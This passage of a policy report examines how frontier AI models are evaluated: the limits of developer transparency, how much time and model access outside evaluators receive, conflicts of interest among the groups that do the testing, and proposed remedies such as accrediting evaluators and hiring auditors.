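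The institute printed clauses from the Code and the American state laws beside the evidence, but the experts graded developers by their own standards and didn't measure compliance. The institute relied on public documents and a survey, which leave out what developers tell the AI Office in confidence. Mistral, for instance, has signed the Code but came last with an F, and it may have given the AI Office information that it hasn't made public.

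*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) proposes a scheme for grading the reports that accompany new models, with 25% of the marks for information on safety evaluations. Under any such scheme, a company that fully describes a weak test could score higher than one that says little about a strong test.

Evidence on earlier voluntary promises is also discouraging. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that companies averaged 34.4% on their commitment to third-party reporting of problems, and eight scored zero. The average for protecting model weights was only 22.9%, though companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret.

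*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds that developers have significant discretion over what to include in reports on internal use, especially under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

### How much time and access outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators can make up for a developer's weak tests only if they have enough time with the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they often get only days. Evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of the Code's 20 business days. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access OpenAI gave an outside evaluator before release was between two and three weeks, or at most 15 business days.

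The Code has exceptions, so a short evaluation doesn't necessarily breach it, but it limits what evaluators can find. In three weeks or less, they can run existing tests and catch obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, build tools for the particular model or repeat tests that went wrong.

Charnock and colleagues also distinguish three depths of access:

| Access | What evaluators can do | Main drawback |
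|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Put questions to the model and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning | They can try only a tiny share of possible inputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word, and fine-tune the model on their own data | They might work out trade secrets, such as the model's size |
| White-box | Examine and change the model's internal activity, and control fine-tuning more fully | They might learn enough to copy parts of the model |

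Evaluators often get only black-box access. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify which kind each model needs. The researchers suggest black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for significant improvements and white-box access for very large ones. This is a sensible starting point but partly circular, because nobody knows how much a model has improved until someone has tested it thoroughly.

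### Who should test

Developers are best able to test their models because their staff know the training data and can test every version during development. But they also have the strongest reasons to hope for a good result. A developer that delays a release for more tests risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes.

Internal checks on this pressure are often weak. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored zero on internal audit. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to overrule its safety advisory group.

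**Private evaluators** have less to gain from any particular release, but they may depend on the developer for access and income. An evaluator that published a damning report might not get access to the next model. The developer can also influence what the public learns. Outside evaluators of Opus 4.7 could publish their findings independently only after Anthropic had reviewed and possibly redacted them. Such a review can be necessary to remove dangerous details, such as instructions for making a pathogen, but readers can't check whether the developer removed anything else.

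Evaluators may also have to rely on the developer's assurances. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model, OpenAI assured METR that the findings didn't contradict its own internal results, which is much less useful than seeing those results.

**Government bodies** don't need developers' money, and some can draw on secret information about weapons. But they are small compared with the industry, and even AISI can't examine every model in depth.

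Companies also hire away officials. Canal, the head of EquiStamp, told Axios that several British officials working with the firm had suddenly resigned and taken jobs at OpenAI. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the report by Ziosi and co-authors on California's law, one co-author has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives developers' safety reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but they show how hard it is to find experts with no ties to the companies they assess.

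The three groups have different weaknesses, so a regulator can be more confident in a result if at least two of them have tested the same capability and reached the same conclusion. Both could still be wrong if they used the same flawed benchmark.

### Proposed remedies

A public body could accredit evaluators that are competent and independent. California has passed laws on assessors and auditors that could lead to such a system. An expert told CIO Dive that the state's framework was a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected.

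The main objection is that accreditation works best when there is an agreed way to do the job. An authority can check whether a laboratory measures lead in water correctly by sending it a sample with a known amount of lead, but no one has a frontier model whose dangerous abilities are fully known. Accreditation could therefore screen out incompetent or conflicted evaluators, but it couldn't guarantee that an approved evaluator was right. Strict entry rules might also leave too few evaluators.

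A register could still make it easier to protect evaluators legally. California's 2025 expert report on frontier AI called third-party assessments "essential" and recommended legal protection for evaluators, similar to that for cybersecurity testers, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). But a criminal looking for hacking instructions could also claim to be testing a model, and a register could let companies check whether someone is a registered evaluator.

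The law could guarantee evaluators a minimum amount of time and depth of access. Developers can object that outsiders might leak trade secrets or dangerous information, or carry knowledge to a competitor. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a release. If the developer keeps changing the model during a 20-day evaluation, the results may not apply to the version it sells.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks. Evaluators could work on the company's premises or examine the model through an interface that withholds the weights. The company could record what evaluators do and limit each person's access. These measures deal better with leaks than with delay, because a thorough evaluation still takes time. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier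 companies. Like the embedded evaluators in California's AB 1, these teams could lose their independence.

An outsider could check a developer's test records and conclusions without repeating every test. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, supports this in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that without strong third-party verification, officials may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases.

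On 3 December 2026, the American companies SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January 2027. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

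An auditor could confirm that a developer ran 300 tests and reported the results accurately, but still miss that the tests were too easy. Martino Lena sees a similar problem for the AI Office, which has to enforce the law partly by using developers' own definitions. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that they made these decisions.

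Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' testing choices visible without dictating them. A developer could still openly make a bad choice. But if one developer stopped after 300 attempts to get around its safeguards and another after 30,000, the AI Office could at least ask the first why it had stopped so soon.
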